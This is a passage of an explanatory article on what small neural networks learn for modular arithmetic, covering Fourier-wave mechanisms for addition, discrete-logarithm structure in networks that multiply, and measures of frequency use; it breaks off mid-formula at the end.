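# What neural networks learn for modular multiplication, subtraction and polynomials

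## What does a network that has learned modular addition compute?

Modular arithmetic replaces each integer with its remainder after division by a fixed whole number p, called the modulus. The possible remainders, called residues modulo p, are 0, 1, ..., p − 1. Modulo 12, for example, 8 + 6 gives 2, just as six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Residues can be added, subtracted and multiplied, so polynomials such as x² + y² can also be evaluated on them.

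Since 2022 researchers have used these operations to study how neural networks learn. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Networks that do modular arithmetic are small enough to analyze in detail. Researchers understand addition best, because they can say what the trained weights compute and can also write down weights that perform addition without any training.

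### The task and the two networks

All the sums modulo p fit in a table with p rows and p columns. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a random part of such a table and tested them on the rest. The share of the table used for training is called the training fraction. Each residue enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, typically a one-hot vector, which is a list of p numbers with a 1 in the residue's position and 0 everywhere else. Nothing in this input shows that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols are numbers at all.

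Power and colleagues worked with p = 97. On division, with half the table for training, their network fitted the training examples almost perfectly in under 1,000 training steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the held-out examples. They gave the name grokking to generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted the training examples perfectly. This delay grows quickly as the training fraction shrinks.

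Two architectures recur in this research. The simpler is the two-layer perceptron that Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, analysed. It has N hidden neurons. Neuron j holds one weight U_j(a) for every possible first input, a separate weight V_j(b) for every possible second input, and a weight W_j(c) for every possible answer. The score of answer c is

score(c) = Σ_j W_j(c) · σ(U_j(a) + V_j(b)),

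and the network's answer is the c with the highest score. The function σ, the activation, is what keeps the whole thing from being a plain sum of a term in a and a term in b. Gromov mostly takes σ(x) = x²; the more common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The other architecture is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind large language models. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs. Its input is a, b and an equals sign. A table called the embedding gives each residue a vector of 128 numbers, which is the same whether the residue appears as a or b. An attention layer then gathers information from both inputs at the position of the equals sign, and 512 ReLU neurons process the result. Finally, a set of weights called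 the neuron-logit map turns the neurons' activity into a score (a "logit") for each possible answer. The network fitted its training pairs early and generalized after roughly 10,000 passes through them.

A perceptron can treat a and b differently from its first layer of weights, whereas the transformer uses the same embedding for both. The residue 5 therefore starts as the same vector in either position, and the transformer can tell the positions apart only through position vectors and attention.

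### Waves on the residues

A neuron's weights for one input form a list of p numbers w(0), ..., w(p − 1). For odd p, any such list is a constant plus a sum of (p − 1)/2 waves:

w(j) = α₀ + Σ_k α_k cos(2πkj/p + φ_k), with k = 1, ..., (p − 1)/2.

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full cycles the wave makes as j runs once through the residues. α_k is the wave's strength, and φ_k is its phase, which sets where the crests fall. Because k is whole, each wave has the same value at j and j + p, as arithmetic on remainders requires. Frequencies above p/2 are redundant, since at whole-number j the cosine with frequency p − k takes the same values as the one with frequency k. That leaves 3 frequencies for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

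The discrete Fourier transform is the recipe that recovers the strengths and phases from the list. For each k, compute

A_k = (2/p) Σ_j w(j) cos(2πkj/p) and B_k = (2/p) Σ_j w(j) sin(2πkj/p).

The strength α_k is then √(A_k² + B_k²), and the ratio of B_k to A_k gives the phase. A list that is a single wave has strength at only one frequency, while a list of random numbers has some strength at every frequency.

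### The addition mechanism

Nanda and colleagues applied this transform to every part of their trained transformer. They found that the network adds by rotating points around circles, in four steps. In these steps, ω stands for 2πk/p.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b into cos(ωb) and sin(ωb), for a handful of frequencies k.
2. The attention layer and the hidden neurons combine these by the angle-sum identities: cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
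3. For each candidate answer c, the neuron-logit map multiplies the two results by cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) and adds them, which gives cos(ω(a+b−c)).
4. The same map adds up these values over the frequencies, so that the score of c is Σ_k cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), up to a weight for each frequency.

Every cosine in the last sum equals 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p. For a wrong c, the cosines take different values and partly cancel.

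The case p = 7 is small enough to do by hand (derivation). Take a = 5 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the score of c = 2 is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For c = 3 the angles are those of one step, and the score is cos(2π/7) + cos(4π/7) + cos(6π/7) = 0.623 − 0.223 − 0.901 = −1/2. Any other wrong answer gives the same three numbers in a different order, so every wrong answer scores −1/2. With fewer frequencies the right answer still wins, by less:

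| Frequencies used | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The pattern holds for every odd prime p (derivation). For a wrong answer, the cosines at all p frequencies from 0 to p − 1 sum to zero, because they are the horizontal coordinates of p points spaced evenly around a circle. Frequency 0 contributes 1, so the other cosines sum to −1. These come in equal pairs, at frequencies k and p − k, and the score counts only one from each pair, so a wrong answer scores −1/2. The right answer scores (p − 1)/2.

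A network doesn't need to use every frequency. With one frequency and p = 113, the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than the closest wrong answer. A few frequencies together make this gap much larger, because a wrong answer that nearly aligns with one wave usually misaligns with another. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues relied on five of its 56 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are its key frequencies, the few that account for most of the strength in a trained network's weights.

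There is direct evidence that the network works this way. Ten patterns over the answers, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the neuron-logit map with an error under 0.55% of its size. A multiple of cos(ω(a+b)) or sin(ω(a+b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neuron activity that feeds each pattern. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines in a + b − c, the loss (the error measure that training minimizes) on held-out pairs fell. Deleting the key frequencies cut accuracy to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved performance, so the periodic patterns are unlikely to be a mere by-product.

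### Weights that add without training

The second step of the mechanism needs products such as cos(ωa)cos(ωb), and a perceptron only adds its two inputs before applying σ. Gromov's construction shows how a square supplies the product. Give each hidden neuron one frequency k and three phases, and set its weights to

U(a) = cos(ωa + φ₁), V(b) = cos(ωb + φ₂), W(c) = cos(ωc + φ₃).

The neuron adds the first two and squares the sum. With α = ωa + φ₁ and β = ωb + φ₂,

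(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β).

The fourth term is a wave in a + b with phase φ₁ + φ₂, which is what addition needs. The fifth is a wave in a − b with phase φ₁ − φ₂ and the same amplitude. The remaining terms depend on a alone, on b alone, or on neither. A squaring neuron therefore produces the sum and difference terms together, and a later part of the network has to keep only one of them.

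The output weight does the choosing. Multiplying by cos(ωc + φ₃) splits every wave into two, one with c subtracted and one with c added. The wave in a + b − c comes out with phase φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃. Gromov imposes the condition

φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃,

which sets that phase to zero. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, wrote out the full product under this condition, and the leftover phases show why it works:

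| Wave in | Strength | Leftover phase |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 1/2 | 0 |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| a − b − c | 1/2 | −2φ₂ |
| a − b + c | 1/2 | 2φ₁ |
| 2a − c | 1/4 | φ₁ − φ₂ |
| 2a + c | 1/4 | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
| 2b − c | 1/4 | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| c | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ |

Now draw φ₁ and φ₂ at random for each neuron and add up many neurons. The first wave has the same phase everywhere, so its contributions pile up: at the right answer they total N/2. All the others have random phases and mostly cancel, leaving a remainder that grows only like √N. The a − b waves are still present in every single neuron; they disappear in the sum over neurons. (A different phase condition would keep a − b instead, and putting a² and b² into the first-layer cosines gives weights for a² + b².)

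Since the cancellation is statistical, accuracy depends on width. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured it for p = 97. With the square activation, Gromov's weights get 20% of sums right with 16 neurons, 62% with 32, 96% with 64 and 99.97% with 128. Gromov observed, without a proof, that the same weights also work with ReLU. With ReLU they need more neurons, getting 75% of sums right with 128 and 99.99% with 512. There are now proofs, including one in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that the probability of a correct answer with ReLU tends to 1 as the width grows.

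In Gromov's trained perceptrons, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clusters sharply around zero even though nobody imposed that condition, which suggests that training finds weights like those in the construction, though it could in principle find others. The trained networks also reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a model trained on compositional arithmetic and finds a neuron whose inputs match Gromov's formula almost perfectly, at frequency 11.

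The table of phases also predicts a flaw in networks that use the same first-layer weights for a and b. In these networks, φ₁ = φ₂ and the output phase is twice the input phase, so the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c also lose their leftover phases and no longer cancel. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found this doubled phase in trained ReLU perceptrons with shared weights. They proved that, for the square activation with every frequency present and balanced phases, false peaks remain at c = 2a and c = 2b. Each is half as high as the true peak at a + b, so the correct answer still has the largest output.

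### Measuring how few frequencies a weight vector uses

To compare trained weights with single waves, Gromov borrowed a quantity from physics, the inverse participation ratio (IPR). Take a weight vector, compute its Fourier coefficients ŵ_ν, and form

IPR = Σ_ν |ŵ_ν|⁴ / (Σ_ν |ŵ_ν|²)².

If m coefficients are equally strong and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/m (derivation), so it ranges from 1 for a single coefficient to 1/p when the strength is spread evenly over all p. The reciprocal of the ratio is therefore roughly the number of coefficients in use. The ratio also depends on the form of the transform (also a derivation). In the complex form, a pure cosine has two equal coefficients, at k and p − k, so its ratio is 1/2, but merging each pair makes the ratio 1. Values from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

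The ratio, averaged over neurons, rises slowly from the start of Gromov's training runs, climbs faster around the time the network generalizes, and keeps climbing after test accuracy reaches 100%. Doshi and colleagues tested whether the ratio identifies the neurons responsible for generalization. They trained perceptrons on half the table modulo 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Some of these networks memorized the false answers while still getting held-out sums right. Removing neurons from the lowest ratio upward erased the memorized answers but left held-out accuracy high. Removing them from the highest ratio downward did the reverse. At least in this setting, the networks use their periodic neurons for addition and the rest for memorization.

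The ratio measures each weight vector separately, so a network whose neurons each use a single frequency scores high even if the neurons together cover every frequency.

### Where trained networks differ

The number of frequencies a network uses can vary with its architecture and training procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that perceptrons with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn essentially all the available frequencies. A trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number, and earlier models with embeddings used about three to seven. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a network trained with a modified learning rule depended on its leading frequencies much as the standard one did, but spread that dependence over more of them.

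In Swaroop's trained ReLU perceptrons, the input weights were close to square waves, which jump between two levels rather than varying smoothly, but the phases of the periodic neurons still satisfied Gromov's condition almost exactly. The condition held even in networks that never generalized, including some that Swaroop trained with 30% of the answers corrupted, which got 0.4% of held-out sums right. Replacing the weights of those networks with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised their accuracy to 95.8%.

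Researchers also disagree about how networks combine the waves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two circuits. The "Clock" multiplies cosines and sines as in the steps above. The "Pizza" averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it, and uses absolute values to recover the angle of a + b from that point. The Pizza's scores carry an extra factor |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, so the correct answer's lead over the others is smallest when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. When the team isolated one circle of the embedding in a transformer with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%.

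Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that these are different circuits. Across hundreds of networks, they looked at the inputs to all the hidden neurons of one frequency together. Those inputs formed the same flat disc in networks with constant attention, networks with learned attention, and networks that add the embeddings directly. Adding two points on a circle produces this shape. The disc appeared even in a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. The only exceptions were perceptrons that received the two embeddings side by side, where the neurons' inputs formed a torus. The torus keeps the angle of a and the angle of b separate, and the disc is a flattened projection of it. Zhong and colleagues had distinguished the circuits mainly by output scores and gradients, so part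 of the disagreement is about where in the network to look. The disc result seems to be the stronger evidence about the first layer, since it covers far more networks, including Zhong and colleagues' own example.

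## Do networks multiply by turning multiplication into addition?

The network that Power and colleagues saw take close to a million steps to generalize was learning division, not addition. Gromov's perceptron also grokked multiplication, but Gromov could not find a formula for weights that multiply. The missing step is to relabel each nonzero residue with its discrete logarithm, so that multiplying residues amounts to adding their labels. Networks are not given these labels, but there is good evidence that they learn them in training.

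### Logarithms modulo a prime

Ordinary logarithms turn products into sums, since log(xy) = log x + log y. Residues modulo a prime have logarithms of their own. Take p = 7 and compute the powers of 3:

3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5, and 3⁶ = 1 again.

Every nonzero residue appears exactly once before the cycle repeats. A number g with this property is a primitive root modulo p, and every prime has at least one. Not every number qualifies: the powers of 2 modulo 7 run 1, 2, 4, 1 and never reach 3. The discrete logarithm of a residue is the exponent that produces it:

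| Residue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm to base 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Adding the logarithms of 4 and 5, which are also 4 and 5, gives 9. The exponents repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and the residue with logarithm 3 is 6. Multiplying 4 by 5 directly gives the same result, because 20 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. In general, g^α · g^β = g^(α+β), so multiplying residues modulo p amounts to adding their logarithms modulo p − 1, and dividing amounts to subtracting them.

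The pattern becomes visible when the rows and columns of the multiplication table follow the order of the logarithms:

| × | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **6** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **5** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted one place to the left. The table for addition modulo 6 has the same form.

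Zero is missing from this table because no power of 3 is a multiple of 7, so zero has no logarithm. Its row and column in the full multiplication table contain only zeros, and no addition table has a row like that. A network that multiplies all p residues therefore needs some separate way of handling zero. (Modulo a composite number, other residues lack logarithms too.)

### Multiplication modulo 113 is addition modulo 112

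The relabelling makes no difference to a network with one-hot inputs (derivation), because the starting weights for every symbol come from the same random distribution and the usual training rules treat all symbols alike. If zero is excluded, training on multiplication modulo 113 is therefore the same problem as training on addition modulo 112 with the symbols renamed, and every outcome has the same probability in both cases. If networks learn addition modulo 112 with waves in the residue, they must learn multiplication modulo 113 with waves in the logarithm.

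This argument is strong but leaves two gaps. First, the trained adders in the previous section mostly worked modulo primes such as 97 and 113, whereas 112 is 16 × 7. Some waves modulo 112 repeat several times across the residues, which never happens modulo a prime. Second, many experiments include zero, so the two tasks are no longer identical. These gaps are a reason to inspect networks trained on multiplication directly.

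### Weights that multiply without training

In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) gave the formula for multiplication weights that Gromov lacked. Gromov had extended the addition weights to sums of transformed inputs, f₁(a) + f₂(b), taken modulo p. Multiplication does not fit that form directly, because logarithms add modulo p − 1. The new weights replace a with log a and p with p − 1.

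The network is a perceptron with N hidden neurons and the square activation. One neuron handles zero. Each of the other N − 1 neurons has a frequency k, two random phases φ₁ and φ₂, and the weights

U(a) = C cos(ω log a + φ₁), V(b) = C cos(ω log b + φ₂), W(c) = C cos(ω log c + φ₁ + φ₂),

where ω = 2πk/(p − 1) and C = (2/(N − 1))^(1/3). These neurons have weight 0 for the residue zero, whether it appears as a, b or c. The zero neuron has U(0) = V(0) = W(0) = 1, and all its other weights are 0.

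When neither input is zero, the zero neuron stays at 0 and the proof follows the one for addition. Squaring and multiplying produce the same nine waves as before, now in the logarithms, and only the wave in log a + log b − log c has no leftover phase. Its contributions add up to a score of 1 at the right answer, while the answer 0 scores exactly 0 and the other answers score close to 0.

If one input is zero, the zero neuron receives 1 and gives the answer 0 a score of 1. The other neurons still respond to the nonzero input, but their contributions each keep a random phase and so mostly cancel. If both inputs are zero, the zero neuron receives 2, squares it, and gives the answer 0 a score of 4 (derivation).

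The constant C matters here because it sets the size of the leftover noise from the other neurons, which the zero neuron's contribution has to exceed. C did not matter for addition, where multiplying all the weights by a constant left the order of the scores unchanged. The paper prints the exponent in C as −1/3, but its proof requires +1/3. With the minus sign, the noise would exceed the zero neuron's contribution (derivation).

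The formula also covers products of powers, a^m · b^n, by multiplying log a by m and log b by n. This includes division, since 1/b equals b^(p−2) for every nonzero b (derivation).

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* also compares these weights with a trained network. The team trained a perceptron with 500 hidden neurons on half the multiplication table modulo 97, and it grokked. For each neuron, they left out the weight entry for zero, put the rest in logarithmic order and computed the inverse participation ratio, which is 1 for the constructed weights. The average ratio rose steadily during training, and the final network contained clearly periodic neurons. This correlational evidence shows that waves in the logarithm appear as the network generalizes, but the ratio does not test whether the phases satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

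### Kernel machines find the same order

A method with no neurons arrives at the same structure. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) uses kernel machines, which compare a new input with every training example and add up contributions from the examples, with more similar examples contributing more. A kernel machine finds the size of these contributions by solving a system of linear equations, without gradual training, and its error on the training examples is zero from the start.

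An ordinary kernel machine measures similarity in a fixed way and gets almost no held-out pairs right on these tasks. The team used a variant, the Recursive Feature Machine, that revises its measure of similarity in a loop:

1. Fit a kernel machine to the training pairs.
2. Measure how strongly its outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, averaged over the training pairs. The result is a matrix with a row and a column for every input coordinate.
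3. Use the square root of this matrix to redefine similarity, and return to step 1.

Step 2 takes derivatives with respect to the inputs, but no step adjusts weights by gradient descent. With p = 61, the machine's accuracy on held-out pairs barely improved for about eight rounds, then rose quickly to 100% for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The matrix from step 2 has 122 rows, 61 for a and 61 for b. For addition and subtraction, the block that links the coordinates of a to those of b has diagonal stripes, because each row is the row above it shifted by one place. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. Multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix changes its strength and phase but not its frequency.

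For multiplication and division, the block shows no visible pattern. When Mallinar and colleagues moved each entry to the position given by the base-2 logarithms of its row and column, the stripes appeared. They left the row and column for zero in place because these contain only zeros.

Number theory fixed this ordering in advance, so the stripes did not come from searching through orderings until a pattern appeared. Sixty residues have about 8 × 10⁸¹ possible orders, and only 16 of them come from primitive roots modulo 61 (derivation). The choice among those 16 doesn't affect the result, because the team proved that a block that is circulant under one primitive root is circulant under all of them.

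The stripes also begin to form before held-out accuracy improves much. Mallinar and colleagues measured how much the reordered entries vary along each diagonal. This variation fell almost steadily over the first ten rounds, even in rounds when held-out accuracy barely changed. They found the same stripes in the first-layer weights of perceptrons trained on half the table. For multiplication and division, these stripes again appeared only in logarithmic order.

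This evidence is also correlational, but the team intervened too. They built a circulant matrix from random numbers, put it in logarithmic order, and used it to transform the inputs of an ordinary kernel machine. The machine could then multiply unseen pairs, and it did better than the one that learned its own features. With 17.5% of the table for training, perceptrons given the same transformed inputs reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs within several hundred passes through the data, while perceptrons given plain one-hot inputs had not reached 100% after 3,000.

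These interventions show that logarithmic order in the inputs is enough for generalization, even when the circulant pattern is random. They do not show that a network trained on plain inputs depends on its internal logarithmic structure, because testing that requires altering the trained network.

The kernel machines also use more waves than necessary. Mallinar and colleagues wrote down a solution with a single frequency, which depends on only four directions in the space of inputs. The matrices learned by both kernel machines and perceptrons spread over many more directions.

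### A transformer trained modulo 113

Transformers can work with far fewer frequencies. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) repeated Nanda and colleagues' addition experiment with multiplication, using the same architecture and training settings. Nguyen left out zero, which gave 12,544 pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them (3,763). It had memorized these by about the 500th pass. Its held-out loss fell sharply between passes 9,000 and 14,000, and by the end it got every held-out answer correct.

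Nguyen sorted the rows of the trained embedding by their logarithms to base 3 and applied the discrete Fourier transform. Four frequencies stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56), each more than five times as strong as the median. By a participation measure, the embedding uses the equivalent of 4.1 frequencies. With the rows in the ordinary order of the residues, the same embedding seems to use all the frequencies, as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) had reported for multiplication.

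The hidden neurons show the same thing. Nguyen recorded each neuron's activity on all 12,544 input pairs and measured how much of the variation belonged to a single frequency. With the inputs in logarithmic order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their variation at one frequency, compared with none in ordinary order. Plots of neuron activity with both inputs in logarithmic order show diagonal stripes, which means that the neurons respond to log a + log b and hardly to the two logarithms separately.

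From these measurements Nguyen infers the four steps of the addition mechanism, with logarithms in place of residues, so that each candidate c gets

score(c) = Σ_k A_k cos(2πk(log a + log b − log c)/112),

where A_k is the strength of frequency k.

All of this evidence is correlational, because Nguyen did not repeat Nanda and colleagues' interventions for addition, which deleted frequencies and replaced parts of the network with formulas. The evidence is strongest for the embedding and the neurons, where there are direct measurements, and weaker for the scoring formula, which Nguyen derives as an approximation. It also doesn't show whether the network combines the waves by the Clock or by the Pizza, since both circuits can use neurons with one frequency each (derivation).

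Ten primes between 59 and 113 gave similar results, with four to seven key frequencies each. At p = 113, about 80% of the random seeds (the starting points for training) led to this mechanism, though the key frequencies varied. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, which somewhat overstates an 80% result, and does not report what happened with the other seeds. *Grokking Beyond Addition*, a study of small transformers on several algebraic tasks, also reports evidence of discrete-logarithm structure in multiplication.

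### Squares, non-squares and the margin

Frequency 56 has no counterpart in addition modulo a prime. Its cosine, cos(π log a), is +1 when the logarithm is even and −1 when it is odd. The residues with even logarithms are exactly the squares, because g^(2m) is the square of g^m, so this wave separates squares from non-squares. For example, modulo 7 with 3 as the primitive root, the squares 1, 2 and 4 have logarithms 0, 2 and 4, and the non-squares 3, 5 and 6 have logarithms 1, 5 and 3.

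The product of two squares or of two non-squares is a square, while the product of a square and a non-square is a non-square. Frequency 56 lets the network rule out half of the candidate answers at once.

The formula shows how much this helps. Suppose that all four frequencies have equal strength, and multiply 4 by 5 modulo 113. The right answer is 20. The table gives its score and the scores of some rivals (derivation):

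| Candidate | Steps from 20 in logarithmic order | Frequency 2 | Frequency 8 | Frequency 47 | Frequency 56 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.88 | −1 | 0.02 |
| 67 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1 | 3.13 |
| 31 | 55 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −1 | 1.77 |
| 93 | 56 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are two steps from the right one in logarithmic order, and each scores about 3.13. They are 67, which is 20 × 9 modulo 113, and 65, which is 20 divided by 9 modulo 113. With equal strengths, each gets more than three quarters of the right answer's score, although Nguyen writes that no wrong answer comes close. The right answer still scores highest for every pair of inputs, because the scores depend only on the distance from it in logarithmic order.

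Without frequency 56, the highest-scoring wrong answer would be 31, with 2.77 against 3 for the right answer, a lead of 0.23. Frequency 56 is a wave that only sorts the residues into two groups. It subtracts 1 from the score of 31 and adds 1 to the score of 20, and the smallest lead over any wrong answer rises to 0.87, almost four times as large.

The network also needs frequency 47 to distinguish a residue from its negative, such as 20 from 93, which is −20 modulo 113. The other three frequencies are even, so their waves take the same values at both residues.

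The labels 2, 8 and 47 depend on the choice of 3 as the primitive root. Another root would relabel the frequencies without changing how many there are, and 56 would keep its label under any root (derivation).

### Deleting frequencies from trained networks

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) comes closest to a causal test inside trained transformers, though its main aim was to remove the delay in grokking. Yildirim modified a one-layer transformer so that the vectors passing through it always have length 1 and only their direction can carry information. The training data were 30% of all pairs modulo 113, including those with zero. Over ten seeds, the modified networks reached 95% accuracy on held-out multiplications after about 2,200 passes when trained without weight decay (a pull on all weights toward zero). Standard networks took 28,000 to 31,000.

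When Yildirim restricted the scores of the modified networks to their five strongest frequencies, accuracy on multiplication stayed above 99.75% for every seed. Because the test alters the network and measures the effect, it is causal evidence that a few frequencies are enough to produce the answers. Yildirim does not specify whether the frequencies for multiplication refer to logarithmic order. They probably do, because Nguyen's similar network had no dominant frequencies in ordinary order. Nobody has yet shown the same result for a standard transformer that multiplies, since the test covers only the modified networks.

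Yildirim trained the same networks on a third task, composing permutations of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters and the addition mechanism does not apply. Standard networks generalized for eight of ten seeds, but the modified ones never did. Restricting the networks to directions therefore speeds up addition and multiplication but prevents generalization on a task with a different structure. This indirectly supports the idea that addition and multiplication both rely on points moving around circles.

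### Why this does not help with large moduli

Cryptographic schemes such as Diffie–Hellman key exchange depend on the difficulty of finding discrete logarithms modulo a large prime. A small transformer that learns discrete logarithms does not solve this problem, because it has no procedure for computing them. Its embedding is a table with one row per residue, and training fills in each row separately, so a residue that never occurs in the training pairs keeps a meaningless row (derivation). For p = 113, the table has 112 useful rows, which an ordinary program could fill faster by listing the powers of 3. For a 600-digit prime, the table would be too large for either the network or the program to store.

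Larger moduli need a different way of writing numbers, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication*, gave a transformer numbers as strings of digits. For example, 216 in base 7 is written as 4, 2, 6. Each model had to learn multiplication by one fixed, secret factor s from examples of a and a·s modulo p, with primes from 83 to 293. At p = 83 the models memorized their training examples perfectly, but for larger primes their training accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. On held-out examples they mostly got nothing right. Their wrong answers missed by 0.30 to 0.33 of p on average, close to the third of p or so expected from random guesses (derivation).

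This failure is consistent with the successes at p = 97 and p = 113 because the task is different. With a fixed factor there are only about p examples, compared with p² in a full table, and each value of a appears in just one. If every number were a single symbol, the held-out symbols would be new to the network, and it could not generalize to them (derivation). Writing numbers as digits avoids that problem, but the network can then no longer look up each number's logarithm in a table, because the logarithm of a number is not a sum of contributions from its digits.

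The training procedure may also have contributed. Lauter and colleagues stopped after at most 5,000 passes, or earlier if the loss on a held-out validation set rose for five passes in a row. In Gromov's experiments, the held-out loss rises to a peak just before grokking begins. A rule that stops training when this loss rises can therefore end a run before the network groks.

Lauter and colleagues also searched for s without a neural network. They treated it as a real number and followed the slope of a loss built from cosines, using examples with small random errors. For seven primes up to 222,553, the search found between 12 and 16 of 20 secrets. At the largest prime, successful searches took from 2,952 to 172,156 steps, which is not consistently fewer than trying every possible s. The loss has one deep minimum at the right value and only shallow ones elsewhere, so from most starting points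 the slope is little help in finding s.

Transformers can still handle large moduli, however. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) describes transformers that continue number sequences generated by modular arithmetic, even when the modulus is as large as 65,536 and did not occur in training. These networks receive a stretch of the sequence rather than a single pair of inputs. They first estimate the modulus from it, then use the prime factors of the modulus to predict the next number. Accuracy jumps when the network has at least three layers, and the sequence length it needs grows more slowly than the modulus.

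## Why did multiplication first appear to use every frequency?

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues concluded that addition uses a few frequencies but multiplication uses all of them about equally. Two years later, Nguyen found four key frequencies in a similar transformer that multiplies. The two results are compatible because the researchers looked for different waves. Furuta's team used the additive basis, whose waves are periodic in the residue itself. Nguyen also used the multiplicative basis, whose waves are periodic in the residue's discrete logarithm. A wave that is simple in the multiplicative basis spreads over the whole additive basis.

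### Two measures of a spectrum

Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, including pairs with zero. They usually trained on 30% of the 9,409 pairs, ran each experiment with three random seeds, and allowed up to 300,000 steps. The networks had the same embedding size and number of neurons as the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed, but no position vectors. Each input consisted of the number a, a symbol for the operation, and the number b.

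The team then applied the Fourier transform to the embedding. For each frequency k from 1 to 48, this gives a cosine coefficient μ_k and a sine coefficient ν_k. Each coefficient is a list of 128 numbers, one for each entry in a residue's vector, and ‖μ_k‖ and ‖ν_k‖ are the lengths of these lists. (The printed formulas sum over only half the residues, but the published code uses all 97, and the derivations below follow the code.)

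To summarize the 96 lengths, the team introduced two measures. Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of coefficients that are more than half as long as the longest of their own kind:

FFD = (1/96) Σ_k ( [‖μ_k‖ > ½ max ‖μ‖] + [‖ν_k‖ > ½ max ‖ν‖] ),

where a bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise. A network with five equally strong frequencies and nothing else would have a density of 10/96, or about 0.10 (derivation).

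Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) compares cosines with sines:

FCR = (1/48) Σ_k min(‖μ_k‖/‖ν_k‖, ‖ν_k‖/‖μ_k‖).

The ratio equals 1 if the cosine and sine are equally strong at every frequency, and 0 if one of them is always missing. It is the same whichever of the two is stronger, so the coefficients are needed to find the direction of a bias.

For addition, the density fell as the network generalized and the ratio stayed high. For multiplication, the density stayed at 1.0 throughout training, the ratio fell, and cosines were stronger than sines. The neuron-logit map showed the same contrast, and the team saw broadly similar trends modulo 59 and 113.

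A density of 1.0 is weak evidence that a network uses every frequency, because an untrained embedding has the same density as the embedding of a network that multiplies perfectly. If the weights start as independent random numbers, all 96 coefficients of the untrained embedding have nearly the same length, so its density is 1 and its ratio is about 0.93 (derivation). Only the falling ratio showed that training had organized the weights.

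### One embedding in two bases

To compare the trained embedding's spectra in the two bases, Nguyen used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Sort the strengths of the n frequencies from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, x_n, and compute

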